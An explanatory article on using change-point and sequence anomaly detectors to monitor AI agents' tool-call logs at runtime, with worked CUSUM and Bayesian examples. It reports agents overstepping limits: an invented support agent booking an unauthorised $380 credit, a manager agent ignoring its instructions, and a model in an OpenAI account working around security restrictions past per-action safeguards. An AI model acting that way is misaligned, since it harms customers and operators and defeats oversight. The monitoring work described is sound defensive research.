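# Change-point and sequence anomaly detection for monitoring AI agents at runtime

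## What does a runtime monitor see, and what is it asked to detect?

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means reading an agent's log while the agent works and raising an alarm when its behaviour becomes unusual. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) that pursues a task by calling tools, for example to query a database, run a command or send a message. It reads the result of each call and then chooses the next one. Two families of statistical methods can do the monitoring. Change-point detection looks for the moment when a stream of observations starts to follow a different probability distribution, and engineers have used it for decades in factory quality control. Sequence anomaly detection looks for series of events that are improbable under a model of normal behaviour. Both are older than language models, but most research applying them to agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

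*TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on securing agents, defines an agent as a policy, a function that maps the history of interactions to the next action. An action is either a tool call or a "finish" action that ends the work. A run (also called a trajectory, episode or session) is one execution of one task, from the prompt to the end. A step is one action together with the result the agent gets back. The invented run below has ten steps. In it, a customer support agent for an online shop was prompted to settle ticket 8812 according to the shop's policy.

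| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result | Error | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_ticket | ticket 8812 | "Kettle arrived cracked, I want my money back" | no | 0.3 s |
| 2 | get_order | order 4417 | kettle, $38.00, delivered 4 days ago, no refund so far | no | 0.4 s |
| 3 | search_policy | "damaged on arrival" | refund within 30 days if a photo shows the damage | no | 0.5 s |
| 4 | get_photo | ticket 8812 | photo of a cracked kettle | no | 0.6 s |
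| 5 | add_note | ticket 8812, "damage confirmed" | saved | no | 0.3 s |
| 6 | issue_refund | order 4417, $38.00 | timeout | yes | 5.0 s |
| 7 | issue_refund | order 4417, $38.00 | timeout | yes | 5.0 s |
| 8 | issue_refund | order 4417, $38.00 | timeout | yes | 5.0 s |
| 9 | issue_credit | customer 207, $380.00 | credit booked | no | 4.1 s |
| 10 | close_ticket | ticket 8812 | closed | no | 3.8 s |

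Before step 9, the agent wrote, "The refund is not going through, so I will give the customer store credit." It then booked a credit of ten times the kettle's price.

### What the log holds

Ordinary logging software can supply every column of this table. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of the tools for running agents, lists three kinds of record that such software collects: metrics (figures such as token counts), logs (timestamped lines about single events) and traces (linked records of everything that one request set off). Whatever a monitor can observe in these records is commonly called telemetry. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that each agent invocation, model call and tool call in a trace becomes a span, or timed step, so latency is recorded without extra work.

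The arguments and results are less likely to be logged. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of standard field names that still has the status "Development", recommends recording the tool's name and requires an error type when a call fails. Arguments and results are opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. Under the default settings, the table above would keep only its tool, error and latency columns. The log would still show the jump in latency at step 6 and the order of the tool calls, but not that step 9 paid out $380.00.

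Research systems log more than that. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly record inputs, outputs and runtime figures, while fewer record the agent's exposed reasoning or its permissions. In the example, someone reading a log without permissions could tell that the agent booked a credit but not whether it was authorized to.

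An outside observer usually lacks the model's weights and its activations (the internal values the network computes as it produces each word). A company that rents a model through an API gets text and tool calls, and sometimes the probability the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word). In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a single-author preprint on small and mid-sized models, Dubey (2026) concedes that activations work better than telemetry for anyone who has the weights, but argues that telemetry is the only option for everyone else. When he removed token probabilities from four collections of runs that contained them, the accuracy of his main detector did not change to three decimal places. The detector did need the structured results of the tool calls, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

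Before a statistical method can use the table, each step has to be turned into numbers. The basic version of Dubey's monitor uses 43 numbers per step, of which 32 encode the text, four summarise how uncertain the model was about its tokens, and seven hold the type of action, the latency, the length of the output and the error flag. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a discussion article by a statistician, gives the general form. Each interaction is a triple $X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t)$ of the prompt or context, the model's response, and the feedback that follows from a user, a tool or the environment. One computes a score $S_t$ from this triple and the history before it, and the detector works on the series $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ In the example, $S_t$ could be the latency. Even a good detector will miss a failure that leaves the score unchanged, so the choice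 of score limits what can be detected.

### Four targets

Step 9 is a single odd step. A $380.00 credit on a $38.00 order is wrong regardless of the steps before or after it, and a fixed rule that no credit may exceed the price of the order would stop it without any statistics.

Suppose instead that the agent had booked $38.00. Every line would then be ordinary, because agents retry failed calls, give store credit and close tickets every day. The problem is the order of the calls. A timeout doesn't show whether the payment went through, so in a healthy run the agent would call get_order again after a failed refund, before paying anything else. The agent skipped that call here, so the customer may receive the money twice. This is a sequence anomaly, a series of steps that is improbable under a model of normal runs even if each step is common. *TrajAD* (2026), a paper on finding such anomalies,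 points out that checks on the final output or on individual tool calls miss errors that belong to the sequence, such as endless loops and redundant actions.

The log also contains an abrupt shift within the run, with the change point between steps 5 and 6. The first five calls took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds and none failed; the last five took 3.8 to 5.0 seconds and three failed. One slow call followed by a return to normal would be an outlier, which statisticians don't usually call a change point. The new level must persist, so classical detectors such as CUSUM add up evidence over several steps.

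Some changes show only across many runs. For example, the shop's agent might give store credit on 2 of every 100 refund tickets before the provider updates the model, and on 15 of every 100 afterwards. Each of those runs might be defensible on its own. Xie lists what can change around a deployed system: the prompts, the user population, the documents it retrieves, the tools, the model version and the refusal policy. To detect such changes, a monitor treats each run as one observation and accumulates evidence over days.

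Runs are hard to compare because agents vary even when nothing has changed. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) reports 290 runs of a toy calculator application on the same formula. Three agents shared the work, all using the open model Llama 3.3 70B. In a few runs, the calculator agent called a tool for evaluating parentheses although the formula had none. In most runs, the manager agent did arithmetic itself, although its instructions told it to delegate and never to call tools. A detector fitted on these runs would therefore treat the breach of instructions as normal and flag the needless but probably harmless call. The paper also gives a condition for how many runs to collect: to be 95% confident of seeing at least once a path that a share $p$ of runs takes, one needs $n$ runs such that $(1-p)^n < 0.05$. With 290 runs, $p$ is about 1%, so any rarer path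 may well look new to the monitor when it occurs.

None of the four targets is the same as failure. An alarm means that the log looks different from before, and the cause may lie outside the agent. *TraceAegis* traces anomalies to two sources, the user's prompt and the tools' responses. In the example, the shop's payment service slowed down at step 6, before the agent had done anything wrong. Conversely, an agent can misread a policy in a fluent, quick and error-free run, which leaves this kind of detector with no signal to detect.

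### Measuring a detector

Detection can be offline or online. An offline method gets the complete log and looks for changes anywhere in it, with the steps after the suspected change as evidence, so it often dates the change more accurately. An online method has to decide after each step from the steps so far. Xie writes the online alarm as a stopping time,

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\},$$

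which in words is the first step $t$ at which a statistic $W_t$, computed from the scores $Z_1$ to $Z_t$ observed up to then, exceeds a threshold $b$. A low threshold gives early alarms and many false ones. A high threshold gives fewer false alarms and later detection, and no setting escapes this trade.

The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs in which the monitor raises at least one alarm. Counting by run is stricter than counting by step. If every step of a healthy run had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of ten-step runs and 63% of hundred-step runs would contain at least one.

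Delay and horizon are both measured from the onset, the step at which a failure or attack begins. In the example, the onset is step 6. A monitor that fires at step 8 has a detection delay of two steps, which is early enough to prevent the credit at step 9. The horizon is the number of steps left after the onset, here four. It limits how much evidence a detector can gather, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without it. Dubey ran the same research task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a small open Qwen model, and his monitor caught 38% of the failures in the Gemini runs and 57% in the Qwen runs. The failing Gemini runs had a median of only four steps left after the onset, against eight for Qwen. At equal horizons, most of the gap disappeared, with rates of 53% and 56%.

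Papers often report AUROC instead, because it needs no threshold. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random bad run higher than a random healthy one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With three bad runs and four healthy ones there are twelve pairs, and if the bad run scores higher in nine of them, the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC measures only ranking, so it can make a detector look good even if it would be of little use in practice. Dubey's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745 on 1,882 agent runs from another group's benchmark, but it caught fewer than 5% of the failures when the threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

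### Why monitor during the run

The alternative is a verifier, a second and perhaps stronger model that scores after each step whether the run is still on course. The usual objection is cost. According to Dubey, judging every step with a second LLM costs more than the agent itself, whereas his monitor, including the code that prepares its input, takes less than a millisecond per step. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that a monitor that makes no model calls took a median of 7 microseconds per run, while the agent's own model calls took 3.6 seconds. But a fast monitor is not necessarily useful. This one mainly caught malformed tool calls. Once the test software showed the agent the correct format of its tools, such calls largely disappeared, and in a replay of logged runs the monitor did worse than picking runs at random.

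An expensive verifier isn't necessarily accurate, either. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a verifier on 161 prompts, and it detected 55% of the failures, with false alarms on 5% of the healthy cases. It is a small model from 2025, and a current one might do better at a higher price. The verifier and the monitor also missed different failures. The verifier found every case in which the agent drifted from its goal but missed most cases of corrupted data, which the monitor caught. These results support running a cheap monitor on every step and an expensive model on the runs it flags.

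The other alternative is to review the log afterwards, which is fine as long as someone can undo what the agent did. In the example, a review would find the $380.00 credit after the customer had received it, and a deleted database or a sent message would be worse. Monitoring during the run can also be too late, because a step usually enters the log together with its result. By the time step 9 is in the table, the shop has booked the credit. To prevent the credit, a monitor must either raise the alarm on the earlier signs in steps 6 to 8 or inspect the call before it executes. Wang and colleagues describe a few systems that intercept sensitive calls this way.

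OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a deployment that depended on such monitoring. The company gave some of its staff access to a model built to work autonomously for very long periods. The model persisted where earlier ones had given up, and it sometimes worked around security restrictions to reach its goal. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access. According to the post, the older safeguards failed because they approved or blocked single actions, and each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. This explanation is close to the second target above.

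OpenAI restored limited internal access after it had written new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model further, given users a better view of long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it happens. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can review the run and let it continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is a developer's account of its own system, and it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Because OpenAI introduced the safeguards and the extra training together, the absence of serious circumvention can't be attributed to the monitor alone. OpenAI says the first version was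 deliberately conservative and that it has kept tuning the monitor to interrupt users less often without weakening the protection.

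## How do change-point detectors decide that something has changed?

A change-point detector compares two explanations of the data it has received so far. One is that nothing has changed, and the other is that the data began to follow a different distribution at some earlier step. The detector raises an alarm once the second explanation fits sufficiently better than the first. The best-known method of this kind is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

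The error column of an agent's log is a simple example. Suppose that 10% of the agent's tool calls normally fail, that this rises to 40% once something breaks, and that each call fails or succeeds independently of the others. Let $x_t = 1$ if the call at step $t$ fails and $x_t = 0$ if it succeeds.

### From the likelihood ratio to CUSUM

The likelihood ratio of an observation $x$ is $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$, where $p_0(x)$ is its probability before the change and $p_1(x)$ is its probability afterwards. If the error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4, an error is four times as probable after the change as before it, while a success is only two thirds as probable (0.6 against 0.9). For independent observations these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. With natural logarithms, each error adds 1.386 to the sum and each success subtracts 0.405.

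In healthy operation the sum drifts down by an average of 0.226 per step, because successes are common. After the change it drifts up by 0.311 per step. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, derives most of the classical detectors from this change in the sign of the drift.

The plain sum would be enough if the fault were either present from the first step or never occurred. Abraham Wald worked out that case in the 1940s with his sequential probability ratio test, which keeps adding observations until the sum leaves a fixed interval and then accepts one of the two hypotheses. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that no other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer independent observations on average. But if a fault began at step 200, the healthy steps would already have pushed the sum down to about −45, and it would take about 145 faulty steps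 just to climb back to zero.

Page's remedy was to restart the test whenever the sum falls to zero or below:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm at the first step at which $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The reset throws away evidence that the system was healthy in the past, which has no bearing on whether it broke later. It also has a second reading. $S_t$ equals the largest sum one can get by starting the addition at any earlier step (or zero, if all those sums are negative). CUSUM therefore tests every possible change point at once, although it stores only one number.

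With $h = 4$ and the calls below, the alarm comes at step 8.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $S_t$ | 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.981 | 2.367 | 3.753 | 3.348 | 4.734 |

The sum last stood at zero after step 2, so the best estimate is that the change happened between steps 2 and 3.

In the customer support run from the previous section, the alarm comes at the same step. The first five calls succeeded, so the sum stayed at zero, and the three refund timeouts then raised it to 1.386, 2.773 and 4.159. Without the reset, the sum would have been −2.03 after the five successes and only 2.13 after the timeouts, too low to trigger an alarm.

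The Shewhart chart, a simpler tool that factories already had, compares each new observation or batch with a fixed limit and ignores everything earlier. If each observation is a single error flag, the chart can only raise an alarm on every error or on none. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, that the chart is still optimal for maximising the chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. CUSUM is somewhat less likely to catch a change at that moment but much better at detecting small, lasting changes.

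### What the threshold buys and costs

The threshold $h$ determines the mean time to false alarm, the average number of steps before the detector fires when nothing has changed. For CUSUM this is at least $e^h$. To show this, we can divide a stream with no change into cycles, each of which starts with the sum at zero and ends when the sum either returns to zero or reaches $h$. The data in a cycle that ends in an alarm are at least $e^h$ times as probable under $p_1$ as under $p_0$. Under $p_1$ the probabilities of all such cycles add up to at most 1, so under $p_0$ they add up to at most $e^{-h}$. The detector therefore goes through at least $e^h$ cycles on average before a false alarm, and each cycle lasts at least one step.

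For $h = 4$ this guarantees a mean of about 55 steps. The guarantee is conservative because it is based on the worst case for how cycles end and how long they last. Adding up the possible paths in the tool-error example gives a true mean of about 450 steps.

The delay depends on how different the two distributions are. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per observation when the data really come from $p_1$:

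$$D(p_1\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_x p_1(x)\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

The divergence $D$ is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. In the example it is $0.4 \times 1.386 - 0.6 \times 0.405 = 0.311$, the same as the upward drift per step found earlier. A sum that climbs by $D$ per step needs about $h/D$ steps to reach $h$, or about 13 steps for $h = 4$. The sequence in the table reached $h$ sooner because half of its calls failed, more than the expected 40%.

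Suppose an operator wants at least 1,000 steps between false alarms. Since $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, the threshold rises to 6.9 and the expected delay to about 22 steps. The guaranteed time between false alarms grows eighteenfold, while the delay less than doubles. But the support run would no longer trigger an alarm. Starting from zero, the detector needs at least five errors in a row to reach 6.9, and that run had three errors and ended two steps later. Short runs like this are one of the main difficulties with agent logs. Because the bound is so loose, an operator who simulated healthy data could probably reach 1,000 steps with a threshold nearer 5.

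Small changes are slow to detect at any threshold. If the error rate rose from 10% to only 15%, the divergence would be 0.012 and the expected delay at $h = 6.9$ would be about 560 steps. Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between delay and false alarms with a simulated stream of normally distributed noise whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. The shift is invisible in a plot of the data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations after it occurred, but a threshold of 1 would have produced a false alarm at observation 112.

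### What Page, Lorden and Moustakides established

Page arrived at his rule by intuition and proposed judging it by its average run length, but he did not prove that it was the best possible rule. Such a proof requires a definition of "best", which is not obvious because the delay depends on when the change happens and on the data before it. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) points out that no single procedure minimises the average delay for every change time.

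Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case delay among all rules with a mean time to false alarm of at least some number $\gamma$. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) paraphrases the worst-case delay as the longest average delay that one can guarantee however the observations behaved before the change. For CUSUM, the delay is longest when the sum is at zero just before the change. If a few chance errors have already raised the sum, the alarm comes sooner.

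Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest achievable one approaches 1, and both approach $\log\gamma / D(p_1\|p_0)$. So no other method can avoid the logarithmic relation between delay and false alarms.

Fifteen years later, Moustakides (1986) showed in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every finite $\gamma$ above 1, not only in the limit. His result is for a version that applies the reset one step later, but with a positive threshold both versions raise the alarm at the same step.

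Lorden's criterion is pessimistic because it assumes the most unfavourable data before the change. In 1985, Moshe Pollak proposed a milder criterion. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Pollak's criterion still takes the worst case over change times, but not over the data before the change. CUSUM is asymptotically optimal under this criterion too.

All of these results assume that observations are independent and follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. Agent logs fit none of these assumptions well. The three timeouts in the support run were retries of one call to one slow service, so they are weaker evidence than three independent errors would be. For language-model systems, Xie suggests that it may be more relevant to ask whether the distribution of the next score given the past has changed. Theory exists for such dependent data,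 but it requires a model of the dependence, and the exact optimality that Moustakides proved does not automatically carry over.

### When the new distribution is unknown

Operators can usually estimate $p_0$ from past healthy runs. They rarely know $p_1$, since a fault may raise the error rate to 20% or to 90%. One option is to pick a value for $p_1$, knowing it may be wrong. *Change Detection Algorithms* suggests choosing the smallest change worth detecting, the most likely change, or the one that would do the most harm if missed.

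The choice matters because CUSUM is optimal only for the change it was designed for. If the true error rate after the change is $q$, the sum in the 40% detector drifts by $1.792q - 0.405$ per step. At $q = 60\%$ it would reach $h = 4$ in about 6 steps, faster than at the design value. At 30% it would need about 30 steps. Below about 23% the drift is negative, so after a rise from 10% to 20% the sum would keep falling back to zero, and only a chance cluster of errors could raise an alarm.

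**Generalised likelihood ratio.** A more flexible detector estimates the new error rate from the data. For every possible starting step $k$ it tries all rates $\theta$ above 10% and keeps the combination that fits best:

$$G_t = \max_{1 \le k \le t}\; \sup_{\theta > 0.1}\; \sum_{i=k}^{t}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}.$$

This works for changes of any size, but fitting the error rate to the data also creates false alarms. Two errors in a row fit a rate of 100% perfectly and score $2\log 10 = 4.6$, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would fire at every such pair. At a healthy error rate of 10%, the first pair arrives after 110 steps on average, whereas CUSUM with the same threshold ran for about 450 steps before a false alarm. The threshold therefore has to be higher, which delays detection and offsets part of the gain. The method also takes more computation, because no simple recursion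 produces $G_t$ from $G_{t-1}$ and the detector must keep track of many starting steps. A related method, which the textbook calls the weighted CUSUM, averages the likelihood ratio over plausible values of $\theta$ instead of taking the maximum, and has the same computational drawback.

**Page-Hinkley.** The Page-Hinkley test monitors a numerical score, such as latency, without using likelihoods, so it needs no model of the data before or after the change. It subtracts the running mean and a tolerance $\delta$ from each observation, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the sum rises more than a threshold above its lowest point. In the support run, with $\delta = 0.5$ seconds and a threshold of 6 seconds, the sum falls during the first five calls, which are quick. The first timeout then raises it by 3.3 seconds and the second by 2.8, so the alarm comes at step 7. The second timeout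 adds less because the first has already raised the running mean. An operator with a trustworthy baseline from earlier runs can avoid this by using a fixed mean. The test is then the ordinary CUSUM for a rise in the mean, with $\delta$ equal to half the shift the operator wants to detect.

**Moving averages.** A geometric moving average blends each new observation into the previous average with a fixed weight $\alpha$, so old observations gradually lose weight. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a starting value of 10%, the estimated error rate reaches 51% after the eight calls in the table above. The average is easy to explain, takes little compute, and doesn't require assuming an error rate after the change. But $\alpha$ fixes in advance how fast old observations lose weight. At $\alpha = 0.2$, an observation's weight halves about every three steps, which suits a large jump but not a slight rise that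 shows only over a hundred steps. CUSUM instead adds up everything since the last reset, so its window lengthens when the evidence accumulates slowly.

Another variant compares the average of a recent window with the average of the window before it. This detector tends to cross its threshold several times around a single change, so the textbook recommends counting crossings before raising the alarm and reports that two are often enough.

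### Weighing all change points together

CUSUM keeps only the most convincing change point. The alternative is to combine the evidence for all of them. Albert Shiryaev did this in the early 1960s by treating the time of the change as random, with the same small probability $\rho$ of a change at every step. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the change has already happened. In terms of the odds $O_t$ (that probability divided by its complement), the update is

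$$O_t = \frac{O_{t-1} + \rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}.$$

The numerator adds the chance that the change has just occurred, and the likelihood ratio then updates the odds for the new observation. With $\rho = 1\%$ and starting odds of zero, the probability of a change over the eight calls reaches 56% after step 6, falls to 46% after the success at step 7, and rises to 78% after step 8. Shiryaev showed that the optimal rule in this setting is to stop as soon as the probability passes a fixed level (Karunamuni and Zhang, *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change*).

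An operator can act on a probability of 78% more readily than on a CUSUM score of 4.7. But the probability depends on $\rho$, the assumed rate at which agents break, and few people know that rate. *Change Detection Algorithms* tests wrong guesses on one simulated stream where the true value was 0.05, and describes a guess of 0.001 as still acceptable and a guess of 0.9 as unacceptable.

If one divides the odds by $\rho$ and lets $\rho$ shrink towards zero, the prior disappears and what remains is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic:

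$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

$R_t$ sums the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest. After the eight calls, $R_t$ is 329 and the largest ratio is 114.

The false alarm rate of Shiryaev-Roberts is easy to bound. On healthy data the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 (here $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3}$), so $R_t$ grows by one per step on average and takes at least $B$ steps on average to reach a threshold of $B$. The same property underlies e-processes, which are running measures of evidence whose error guarantee holds however often one checks them. At a threshold of 55, Shiryaev-Roberts would have fired at step 6 of the example, two steps before CUSUM with $h = 4$. This comparison favors Shiryaev-Roberts, because both settings guarantee an average of at least 55 steps between false alarms but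 CUSUM's actual average is much higher.

*Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) contrasts CUSUM's optimality under Lorden's worst-case criterion with Pollak and Tartakovsky's proof that Shiryaev-Roberts minimises an average delay corresponding to a change in the distant future. The second criterion fits a monitor that watches a service for months and restarts after each false alarm better than one that watches a single run of ten steps. When the time between false alarms is long, the delays of both methods grow as $\log\gamma/D$, so choosing between them usually matters less than choosing $p_0$ and $p_1$.

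### Bayesian online change-point detection

The methods so far look for one change from a known normal state. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, allow any number of changes and don't need to know the distribution before or after any of them. They track the number of observations since the last change, $r_t$, which they call the "run length" (unrelated to the length of an agent's run). At each step $r_t$ either grows by one or drops to zero, and the algorithm keeps a probability for each possible value.

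It needs two ingredients. The hazard $H$ is the probability that the current segment ends at this step. If changes are equally likely at all times and occur every $\lambda$ steps on average, $H = 1/\lambda$. The predictive probability $q_t(r)$ says how probable the new observation is, given only the last $r$ observations. For tool errors, if every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the predicted probability of an error after $a$ errors in $r$ calls is $(a+1)/(r+2)$. The update is then

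$$P(r_t = r+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\; q_t(r)\,(1-H),$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_{r} P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\; q_t(r)\,H.$$

The first line covers the case where the segment continues, and the second adds up the probability that it ends. Dividing these values by their total gives probabilities that add up to 1. Probability shifts from segments that have predicted the data badly to those that have predicted them well.

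With $\lambda = 20$, the support run gives the following probabilities. What is left over in each row belongs to changes at other steps.

| After step | No change since the start | Change between steps 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 5% |
| 6 | 67% | 14% |
| 7 | 47% | 26% |
| 8 | 29% | 37% |

After the third timeout, the algorithm correctly identifies a change between steps 5 and 6 as the most probable explanation, without needing the healthy or faulty error rate in advance. The probability of that explanation is only 37%, but a detector that has to learn both rates from eight calls can't do much better.

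The output is a set of probabilities, so the user still has to choose an alarm rule. With a constant hazard, the two lines above make the probability of $r_t = 0$ equal to $H$ at every step, whatever the data, so that probability cannot be used to trigger an alarm. The rule has to use either the total probability of a change within the last few steps or a sudden drop in the most probable value of $r_t$. In the support run, that value drops from 7 to 3 at step 8.

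The recursion relies on two assumptions, which *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) states explicitly. Given the time since the last change, the probability of a new change does not depend on the earlier data, and the next observation does not depend on earlier segments. The detector therefore has to relearn a system's normal state from scratch when the system returns to it after a fault. Adams and MacKay also assume that the observations within a segment are independent.

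The number of possible values of $r_t$ grows with every observation, and so does the work per step. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least probable values once their total weight falls below a small limit such as 0.0001, which keeps the average work per step roughly constant. They tried the method on measurements from a borehole, daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters. In the borehole data, the drops in $r_t$ matched the visible jumps well. These results show that the method is workable, but they were presented as plots without false-alarm rates or delays, so its reliability as an alarm was not measured.

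### An example from language-model traffic

*Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) adapts Bayesian online detection to streams with trends and daily cycles. Its algorithm considers at most one change at a time, which lets the data after the change depend on the parameters from before it, as when a level shifts but the daily rhythm stays the same. To limit computation, it merges neighbouring candidate change points that imply similar behaviour after the change, rather than discarding improbable ones.

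Pruning can't recover a discarded candidate that later data would have favoured, and this hurt its performance in simulations. In one simulation, the mean shifted after 1,000 observations, the noise level was unknown, and each approximate method could keep 50 candidates. The exact calculation and Bagel both took 282 observations on average to detect the shift, while pruning took 306. The methods differed more in how well they dated the change. Each reported a set of steps that should have contained the change with 95% probability. The true probability differed from 95% by an average of 57 percentage points for pruning and 0.3 for Bagel.

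Yang and colleagues applied Bagel to one week of coding requests sent to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2024. They divided the week into 2,016 five-minute bins and monitored the mean number of tokens generated per request in each. They used the first day, a Friday, as the healthy baseline and set the threshold so that 10% of simulated six-day streams without a change would produce a false alarm. After each alarm, the detector adopted the new pattern as its baseline.

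| Estimated change (bin) | Alarm (bin) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 407 | 7 bins (35 minutes) |
| 675 | 953 | 278 bins (about 23 hours) |
| 981 | 1001 | 20 bins (100 minutes) |

The detector quickly caught the first and third changes, which shifted both the overall level and the daily pattern. The second change mainly altered the daily pattern, a difference that becomes apparent only as the day goes on. The detector raised the alarm for it only 28 bins before the third change.

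These delays are measured from estimated change points because the true ones weren't labelled. The only check on the estimates was that they coincided with visible shifts in the data. The changes fall on Saturday, Sunday and Monday mornings, so the detector may have picked up little more than the difference between weekdays and the weekend. The baseline was a single Friday, and a longer one might have treated some of that difference as normal. More importantly, the data measure workload rather than agent behaviour, since the number of tokens generated per request depends heavily on what users ask for.

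## What goes wrong when these detectors run on agent logs?

A factory sensor usually takes readings at fixed intervals, so it makes no difference whether a detector counts readings or seconds. An agent may take its next step after one second or, if a person has to approve it, after an hour. CUSUM updates once per step, however long the gap. Other monitors use a moving average with a half-life in seconds, which decays towards its resting value between steps and loses more evidence the longer the gap.

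### Steps and seconds

*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested how much this matters on 20 recorded runs of a coding agent working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each run had 25 to 59 steps. The monitor keeps a score between 0 and 1, called "frustration". Eight fixed rules raise the score when a step looks like a setback. The score decays toward a resting level of 0.10, with the gap halving every 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm at every step where the score is at least 0.7.

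The recorded runs had no timestamps, so Modgil replayed each run with a fixed artificial interval between steps, once for each of nine interval lengths. In the table, an alarm is constant if the score was 0.7 or higher on at least 90% of the steps after it first reached 0.7.

| Interval | Runs reaching 0.7 | Runs with a constant alarm | Alarms per run (fewest / median / most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 | 20 | 5 / 18 / 47 |
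| 1 s | 20 | 20 | 3 / 18 / 47 |
| 5 s | 19 | 17 | 0 / 16 / 47 |
| 15 s | 14 | 2 | 0 / 4 / 28 |
| 30 s | 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 5 |
| 60 s | 1 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| 150 s or more | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The agent took exactly the same actions in every row. At one second per step, all 20 runs ended with the monitor in permanent alarm. At 60 seconds or more per step, it raised almost no alarms.

To find out where real agents fall in this range, Modgil timed five debugging runs of a simple scripted agent that used the small model gpt-5.4-mini. The median of the 65 intervals was 1.53 seconds and the longest was 15.87 seconds, so this agent would have set off the constant alarm. In version 1 of the paper, Modgil concluded that real coding agents in general work at this pace. In version 2, Modgil limits the claim to the setup measured and cites a companion paper in which a commercial coding agent with stronger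 models acted more slowly, and in which the score never reached its maximum in the shorter sessions.

The software around the model also affects how fast an agent works. *ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in several agent programs, and with the same model, the slowest program took 1.5 to 3.3 times as long as the fastest. A monitor tuned in one program could therefore behave quite differently in another.

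The study began with a bug in the replay code for an earlier preprint, *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026). The preprint reported constant alarms on five runs and attributed them to agents accumulating frustration faster than it decayed. An audit then showed that the code had passed a time step of zero, so the score had never decayed. A later erratum adds that none of the monitor's eight rules could lower the score. Across the 20 runs, the rules produced 765 signals, none of them a sign of recovery. Only the passing of time could lower the score, so the constant alarm at a fast pace in the table is partly a result of this design.

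To check that the effect didn't depend on the emotion model, Modgil built two simpler monitors that used only whether each step had returned an error. One added 0.15 per error and decayed with the same half-life of 150 seconds. It was in constant alarm on all 20 runs at an interval of zero but never reached its threshold at intervals of 60 seconds or more. The other, a CUSUM, added 0.9 for an error, subtracted 0.1 for a success and raised an alarm at 1.0. Its alarms were identical at all nine intervals because its calculation doesn't use time.

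However, this CUSUM was not a good detector. The paper reports that it raised 26 alarms, apparently in the typical run. Between 9% and 64% of the steps in a run returned errors, and the sum climbed on average in runs where the rate exceeded 10%. Counting steps solves the problem of pace, but the operator still needs a realistic estimate of the error rate in healthy runs.

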